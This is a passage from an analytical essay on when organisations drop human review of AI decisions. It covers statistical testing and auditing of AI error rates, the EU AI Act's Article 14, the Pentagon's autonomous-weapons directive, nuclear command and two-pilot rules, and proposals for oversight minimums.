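Other studies used very different margins. Kelly and colleagues allowed the AI's sensitivity to fall 5 percentage points below the first human reader's. That reader found 43.7 percent of cancers, including those that appeared during the next 39 months, so the AI could have missed about one in nine of the cancers the reader found and still passed. It actually found 54.1 percent. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* describes a test that the software could pass while scoring almost 15 points below nurses.

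A margin in percentage points is especially risky when errors are rare. If reviewers make one serious error in 1,000 cases, a margin of one point would let a system pass with ten times as many. But a smaller margin requires checking more cases. Suppose an organisation compares two groups of cases, both with a true error rate of 2 percent, and wants an 80 percent chance of passing.

| Margin | Cases needed in each group |
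|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,400 |
| 0.5 points | 9,700 |
| 0.2 points | 60,600 |

An organisation that wants to drop review has a reason to choose the first row, and if it chooses after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a margin that the system meets. It should publish the margin before seeing the results. Even medical researchers often fail to do this. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that researchers stated the margin at registration in only 9.2 percent of 327 recent treatment trials. In an older set of published trials, researchers justified the margin in 41 percent.

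Margins can also compound. If each new version of a system may be up to 20 percent worse than the last, errors could double after four versions without any version failing its test. Testers should instead compare each version with the original human standard.

The fairest test of whether to withdraw review would assign cases at random to the system alone or to the system with a reviewer. People who don't know which group a case came from would then judge the results. This would show directly whether the reviewers were helping at all, but few organisations have done it.

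Even a very large study may include too few cancers in a small group to show whether the AI is as good as a human reader for that group. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas in Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the first reader's. It still failed the 5-point test because the group had so few cancers that the reader's true sensitivity could have been 10 points higher than the AI's. This failure is not evidence that the AI is worse for these women, but a hospital can't claim to have shown that it is as good.

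### What disappears with the reviewers

Suppose a company makes 20,000 decisions a month, 400 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors. The company then has 320 corrected cases a month to learn from. When review ends, it has none, and it can't tell from the decisions alone whether errors have halved or doubled.

Appeals replace only part of this information. Suppose 200 of the 400 errors are wrongful refusals, and in the other 200 the system overlooked someone's illness or entitlement. If a tenth of the wrongly refused people appeal successfully, the company learns of 20 errors. If overlooked cases then triple to 600, it still learns of only 20, because the people overlooked don't know to appeal. Appeals also fall when the company makes appealing harder. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According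 to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to say how common a side effect is.

Some changes are easy to see without reviewers. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites, where it read new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016. In 2023, it marked 11.3 percent of women for recall at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, two to three times the rate of the first human readers. Because the researchers only had to count recalls, they spotted this after about two weeks and adjusted the threshold. A rise in missed cancers would have been much harder to notice, because screening found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women and the weekly figures fluctuated.

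### Ways to keep measuring errors

The simplest replacement for review is to have auditors redo a random sample of finished decisions without seeing the system's answers. This gives a fair estimate of the error rate if the auditors are good at the task.

Auditing only the cases where the system is unsure saves time but misses its confident mistakes. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, recommend drawing a random sample from each band of confidence and weighting the results by the size of the band, which works even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. They tried this on 8,000 exam questions that the language model GPT-5.5 had answered with 80.5 percent accuracy. With 200 checked answers, the accuracy estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of that size. More elaborate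 selection also brings modest savings. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), a method that learned which cases to send to people needed 10.4 percent fewer human labels than uniform sampling. Choosing the cases on which several AI judges disagreed did markedly worse.

Tracking outcomes doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, and it can reveal mistakes that the system and the auditors share. But outcomes arrive late, sometimes after several updates to the model, and they are missing wherever a decision prevented them (the selective labels problem). Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*) argue that auditors should therefore keep estimating the risk that a system has broken its requirements, rather than wait for certainty.

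Planted test cases are the best way to study rare dangers. Suppose one renewal request in 100 mentions a symptom that should stop the renewal. Testers write 300 such requests, and the system stops them all. By the rule of three, it misses fewer than 1 percent of such requests, so these misses make up fewer than one in 10,000 of all requests. Getting the same result from ordinary requests would take about 30,000 of them. This holds only if the planted requests resemble real ones and the estimate of one in 100 is right, and it covers only dangers the testers thought of. Planted cases can also include deliberate attempts to beat the system, which a random sample of past decisions doesn't measure.

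A newer method uses a second AI model to extend a small human sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without trusting the model. It labels a large number of cases, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the model's labels are:

estimated error rate = share the model marks wrong among all cases − (share the model marks wrong in the sample − share people mark wrong in the sample)

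Suppose the model marks 2.5 percent of 20,000 decisions as wrong. In a separate random sample of 500, it marks 12 as wrong and people mark 10, including 9 of the same decisions. The model's share in the sample is 0.4 points too high, and subtracting that from 2.5 percent gives an estimate of 2.1 percent. The margin of error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for the human labels alone. To get the same margin without the model, people would have to check about 1,140 decisions.

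The benefit depends on how often the second model and the people disagree. Here they disagreed on 4 decisions out of 500. If they had disagreed on 10, as often as the original system was wrong, there would have been no benefit, even though the second model would still have been 98 percent accurate. A more accurate original system therefore needs a more accurate checker. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version that adjusts how much the estimate relies on the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable weight, this estimate is no less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

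Choi and colleagues tested a related method on 56 pairs of models, with one model judging the other's answers. The method needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only six pairs, and for none on a second test that used images. It did best when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needing about 31 percent fewer labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its judgments were correct 84 percent of the time, yet the method needed four times as many human labels as a plain audit. An organisation that already uses the strongest system it can get may have no model good enough to check it.

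### A monthly audit of 500 decisions

The company with 20,000 decisions a month had a 2 percent error rate when review ended. Every month, auditors re-decide 500 random cases. At ten minutes each, this takes 83 hours, while reviewing every case would take more than 3,300. The auditors expect to find 10 errors, but the number varies by chance, so the company investigates only if they find 16 or more. If the error rate is still 2 percent, they will find that many in about 5 percent of months.

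| Cases audited | Errors that trigger an investigation | Error rate the audit would detect 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one month) | 16 | 3.8% |
| 1,500 (three months) | 40 | 3.0% |
| 6,000 (a year) | 139 | 2.5% |

The error rate has to nearly double, from 400 wrong decisions a month to about 760, before one month's audit is likely to reveal the increase. If the rate rises to 2.5 percent, the company makes 100 more mistakes a month, and a single audit has only about a one in five chance of triggering an investigation. Combining several months of audits detects smaller changes, but the mistakes continue in the meantime. At a 3 percent error rate, the company would make 600 extra wrong decisions over three months.

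This precision depends on the number of cases checked, so a rule that sets only a percentage can provide very little precision. At the pilot's pace so far, Utah's planned 10 percent sample would contain six or seven renewals a month.

If the auditors wrongly reject 3 percent of correct decisions, they will report about 15 false errors alongside the 10 real ones, so a second person should confirm each error before it counts. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. Even if the system never changes, the company has roughly a 45 percent chance of at least one investigation over twelve months. "Anytime-valid" methods, like those in the two auditing papers above, keep the overall chance of a false alarm low however often the auditors check the results.

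The audit is weakest at detecting serious errors. If one error in 20 is serious, the system makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions, and most monthly samples will contain none. Suppose the company investigates whenever a sample contains at least three serious errors. If serious errors triple from 20 a month to 60, the audit has only about a one in five chance of triggering an investigation that month. The company would need to test for these errors with planted cases or keep human review of the decisions where they could occur.

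## Oversight minimums that do not depend on the accuracy figure

When an organisation decides for itself which cases humans will keep reviewing, it saves money by choosing few. A legislature or regulator can take that choice away by setting an *oversight minimum*, an amount of human checking required regardless of the system's reported performance.

Every rule that requires a minimum level of human oversight comes under pressure. As a system's accuracy figures improve, managers question whether review is still needed. Reviewers cost money every month, and most of the harm they prevent is invisible. In a war or an epidemic, somebody will argue that there is no time for review. An organisation can also follow the rule in name only, by employing reviewers who approve whatever the system proposes.

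### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and policing, but not systems used only for military purposes. The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

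These duties apply however accurate the system is. But the oversight only has to be "commensurate" with the risk, so a developer can argue that a system with fewer errors needs less of it. The Act also sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that reviewers must catch. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that this approach assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the experiments on reviewers give good reason to doubt.

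A company might satisfy an undemanding inspector with an override button, a training course and a reviewer who has ten seconds for each case. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control, because the reviewer has the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Article 14 has the same aim but gives inspectors no way to measure whether oversight achieves it.

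The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces and produce 100 false matches. If two checkers each wrongly confirm a fifth of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, the police stop 4 innocent people. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, they stop 20. The second check therefore adds little unless the two people work separately.

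The Act's preamble lets the system's operator be one of the two checkers, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. An inspector could at least search the logs for confirmations made a second apart. EU or national law can also drop the two-person rule for police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This exception is large because these authorities are the most likely to use the technology.

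National regulators cannot yet enforce Article 14, which will carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the delayed uses. The EU's reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

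Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt, and developers can keep selling new copies, so a company can avoid Article 14 by launching in November 2027. A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly, even to fix a fault. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

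The amendment also weakened a related duty on companies, which must still support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for some products if other EU safety law gives equal protection.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

A Pentagon policy, issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgment can consist of deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets.

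The procedural requirements are firmer. Some autonomous weapons need approval from a group of senior officials as well as the usual legal review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must also retest a system if its operation changes, for example through machine learning. Few other rules require new test results after such a change.

The Pentagon enforces the directive on itself. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and outsiders can't tell how often the review is waived. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

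The definitions in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* offer an easier way around the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. A database like Lavender chooses people but does not fire at them, so an American equivalent would probably fall outside the directive even if officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes another gap. Some weapons that could act alone count as semi-autonomous only because current policy requires an operator to approve their targets. A commander could drop that requirement without changing the weapon.

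In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. His memorandum also requires a yearly review, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision schedule before, and that the new one is meant to keep up with AI's growing abilities.

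In a letter to Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste. He quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* stressed that the president had also told the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. Two weeks after the deadline, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026).

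Congress may give the rule a stronger legal basis. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary could not then delete the phrase, but could still interpret it loosely, because the bill doesn't explain what such judgment would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These reports might do more good than the phrase, since they would give people outside the Pentagon something to check.

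### International promises about weapons

In November 2026, governments at a UN conference decided to develop international rules for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had been working on recommendations since 2024 (Lieber Institute, *Human Responsibility Retained*, 2026). The United States and Russia have opposed a binding treaty.

The rules are still being negotiated, so no army has to follow them yet. Any government can block the result because the talks work by consensus. The Lieber Institute describes sharp disagreement between delegations in March. Even countries that fight together describe the human role differently. Australia's military partners use three wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

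A treaty that required "meaningful human control" would leave each army to decide what is meaningful. Limits on what a weapon may attack, over how large an area and for how long, would be harder to evade. An inspector with access to the records could check, for example, whether a weapon had searched for targets for more than an hour, while it would be harder to check whether a commander's control had been meaningful. The Red Cross recommended limits of this kind in 2021.

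The United States and China made a narrower promise when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments announced that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They issued statements rather than signing a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

Still, this minimum can withstand some of the pressures to remove oversight. It requires almost no resources, because the decision arises so rarely. Better accuracy figures also don't justify dropping it, because nobody can measure how well a warning system detects real nuclear attacks. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm every ten years, and an attack comes once in a thousand years. The system is right on more than 99.9 percent of days, yet only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

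In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles, a fact the system did not take into account.

Time pressure is the main threat to this promise. A leader might have ten minutes to respond to an attack, and if AI has filtered all the warnings and drawn up the options, the leader controls the decision but can't question the information behind it. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy went further than the Lima statements by promising to keep people involved in all actions critical to *informing* the president's decision. That rule is better, but it is just as hard for another country to verify.

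### Two pilots in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. Manufacturers proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, because the aircraft are already highly automated. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which enforces the rule, would consider this only if it was as safe as having both pilots at work. In 2025, after a research project that included two simulator experiments, EASA concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

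In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) found no technology or procedure that could replace the checks pilots make on each other. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only when the resting pilot returned and they reconsidered the decision together. An earlier simulation suggested that pilots notice a colleague's incapacitation within about 90 seconds on average, and existing sensors could not detect it as well as a person can.

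Some results were reassuring. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot at the controls, although the experiment was small and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. The researchers did not show that the proposal was dangerous. They repeatedly wrote that they couldn't estimate how well the new systems would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. This lack of information counted against the manufacturers because they had to prove safety, but it would have helped them if regulators had been required to prove harm.

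To change this minimum, manufacturers have to show that one pilot with new equipment is as safe as two pilots. A figure for the autopilot alone is not enough. EASA also wants the equipment's benefit proven on flights with two pilots first. It has postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the conclusion was no surprise because EASA had already said that cockpits would have to change.

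The financial pressure to drop the two-pilot rule has been weaker than it could be. Rutten and colleagues expected the proposal to save little unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, whereas Meta's sources expected AI moderation to save billions. Exceptions could also gradually weaken the rule. One pilot may already nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and the manufacturers' plan would have let one pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours.

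### Six proposals

Lawmakers could choose from several stricter minimums. They differ in which pressure they resist worst and in how an organisation could get around them.

| Proposed minimum | Who could enforce it | Hardest pressure | How an organisation could hollow it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides before irreversible harm | Courts, including military courts | Urgency | Approve many cases at once |
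| A person hears appeals, with time and authority to overturn | Courts and data protection authorities | Cost | Make appealing difficult |
| An independent reviewer rechecks a fixed share of cases | The industry's regulator | Better figures | Choose the cases or the reviewer |
| Minimum time per case and maximum caseload | Inspectors with access to logs | Cost | Leave cases open on screen unread |
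| Review returns after an incident, update or new threshold | The industry's regulator | Urgency | Call every update minor |
| Staff stay able to resume the work | Inspectors who run drills | Cost | Keep names on a list without practice |

**A human should make any decision that could cause irreversible harm.** Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, supports this rule in war despite having made a terrible decision there. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to locate the enemy. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two of the platoon's own soldiers.

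Ramos accepts that AI might have spotted contradictions in the information, but argues that it can't judge people's intentions in close combat and should not make the decision. The claim that AI can't judge intentions is about performance, so better systems could disprove it. Ramos immediately told the commander afterward that the decision and the responsibility were his own, and this gives the rule more lasting support.

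The rule needs a narrow definition of harm. The harm from a missed melanoma can be irreversible, so a broad definition would bring back a second read for every lesion that DERM clears. Lawmakers could limit the rule to harm that a decision deliberately imposes, such as killing someone, imprisoning them or taking away their child. They could also exempt weapons that stop incoming missiles, because people may die within seconds if the weapon has to wait for a person's approval. By contrast, an army that has no time to examine a suspected militant can usually choose not to attack. To prevent bulk approvals, the law should require a separate record of the reasons for each target.

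One minimum is the right to appeal to a person. Article 22 of Europe's data protection law already provides something like this for many automated decisions. Making a system more accurate may not give reviewers much less work. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 2 percent of everyone else, reviewers hear 228 appeals and should uphold 30. If an improved system refuses the same number of people but only 10 wrongly, the same appeal rates still produce about 203 appeals, of which reviewers should uphold 3.

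The work of reviewing appeals has barely shrunk, and the share of appeals that deserve to succeed has fallen from 13 to 1.5 percent. Managers will call the process a waste, and reviewers who almost never see a valid appeal may start to overlook the few they get. A regulator could check for this by submitting test appeals against decisions that contain a clear error. The law should also delay carrying out a decision until the appeal is over, where that is safe, because someone who wins after being evicted has already lost the flat.

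American rules for cervical smear tests have for decades combined versions of two of these minimums, independent rechecking and limits on speed. In 1987 newspapers reported that some laboratories were rushing technicians through slides and missing cancers, and Congress passed a law the next year. The resulting rules apply to every technician, however accurate. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes. Before patients get their results, a senior colleague must recheck at least 10 percent of the cases each technician finds negative.

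Automation has already loosened the limit on how many slides a technician may examine in a day. If the technician looks only at the parts of a slide that a machine selects, the slide counts as half, so the daily maximum rises to 200. This is reasonable if the machine selects well, but the time allowed for human checking now depends on trust in the machine. The rechecking is also not fully independent, because the laboratory's own staff do it.

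A regulator could select past AI decisions from the operator's records for rechecking, appoint the reviewers and charge the operator for the work. It should require a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage. Rechecking can take place weeks later, so urgency is not a reason to skip it, even in war. An inspector general with access to secret intelligence, but outside the chain of command, could examine 200 past strikes a month without delaying any new ones. Rechecking can't replace a human decision before a strike, because the findings would come too late for the people killed.

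A minimum review time is most useful for exposing reviews that were too fast to be genuine. An inspector can divide the hours worked by the number of decisions and find, for example, that reviewers had 1.2 seconds per decision. But staff can leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it, so inspectors would still need to plant errors to find out whether reviewers are paying attention.

**Automatic return of review.** For Lavender, this rule would have restored full examination of targets each time the army lowered the threshold. The rule is easy to write for thresholds, because a number either changed or did not, but harder to write for model updates. Suppose a company updates its system every two weeks and must review 3,000 decisions after each update, at ten minutes each. That takes 500 hours, so the company has good reason to call its updates minor or to postpone a useful fix. A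 regulator could reduce the work by requiring review only where the old and new versions disagree, plus a small random sample of the rest.

An incident can trigger review only if somebody notices it, and Meta took 44 days to find the fault in Instagram's account recovery. A fixed expiry date for reduced oversight would help, with full review returning for a week every year even if nothing seems wrong.

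**Staff who can resume the work.** The other minimums won't last if the people who could do the checking have left or forgotten how. Being available is not enough. The resting pilot in EASA's project is available, but may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Reviewers who haven't handled a case for two years would need far longer to be ready.

Some professions already require a minimum amount of practice. Airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before they carry passengers, and American radiologists who read mammograms must read at least 960 every two years. An organisation that makes 20,000 decisions a month would need about 22 full-time reviewers to check them all at ten minutes each. If it audits 500 cases a month, it could share them among 22 employees who mostly do other work. Each would decide about 23 cases a month, which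 takes less than four hours. That may not be enough practice to keep anyone expert, but it takes no more staff time than giving the whole audit to one person. Inspectors could test the arrangement by switching the AI system off for a day without warning.

### When a minimum costs lives

The main objection to a fixed oversight minimum is that it still requires human review after that review has stopped helping. This does the most harm where reviewers are scarce. Suppose 10,000 people need a chest X-ray to screen for tuberculosis, and 100 of them have it. Software alone finds 90 cases. If a radiologist must check each result, the programme finds 97 percent of cases among the people it screens, but the radiologists have time for only 4,000 people. The programme then finds about 39 cases, 51 fewer than the software alone would find.

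In 2021 the World Health Organization issued a recommendation allowing software to replace human readers in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over. A law that required a radiologist to check every X-ray would do the most harm in countries with the fewest radiologists.

The objection is very strong against rules that make people wait for a reviewer, but much weaker against appeals, independent rechecking and drills, which delay few decisions and cost far less than full review. A legislature can therefore apply those measures widely and require review before a decision only for a short list of severe harms. NHS England's rule on second reads for black and brown skin is similarly limited, covering one group of patients for three years.

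Lawmakers could also make an exception where people would get no service without the machine. The exception should cover only shortages that the operator did not cause, so that a hospital could not dismiss its radiologists and then use the shortage to qualify.

A minimum can also change when the evidence does, and a regulator can ask for evidence other than the accuracy figure a company advertises. As with the two pilots, the operator would have to compare the system alone with the system plus a well-supported reviewer, publish the results and let someone without a financial interest judge them. Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms assigns the burden of proof similarly. The law must permit trials in which some cases go without review, because otherwise nobody could collect the evidence for relaxing the minimum.

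Waiting for that evidence may lead to deaths. If a system would save 50 people a year and the trial takes three years, 150 people it would have saved will die before the rule can change. A regulator that keeps the rule should publish its own estimates of those deaths and of the harm it expects the reviewers to prevent.

Some people would require a human decision to kill even if the machine were perfect, so published evidence can't settle whether to keep that requirement. Whether the other minimums last depends largely on the purpose of their scheduled reviews. A memorandum meant to speed up deployment now requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year to keep pace with AI. EASA will reconsider its rule around 2030, and will keep requiring a second pilot unless somebody shows that flying without one is as safe.
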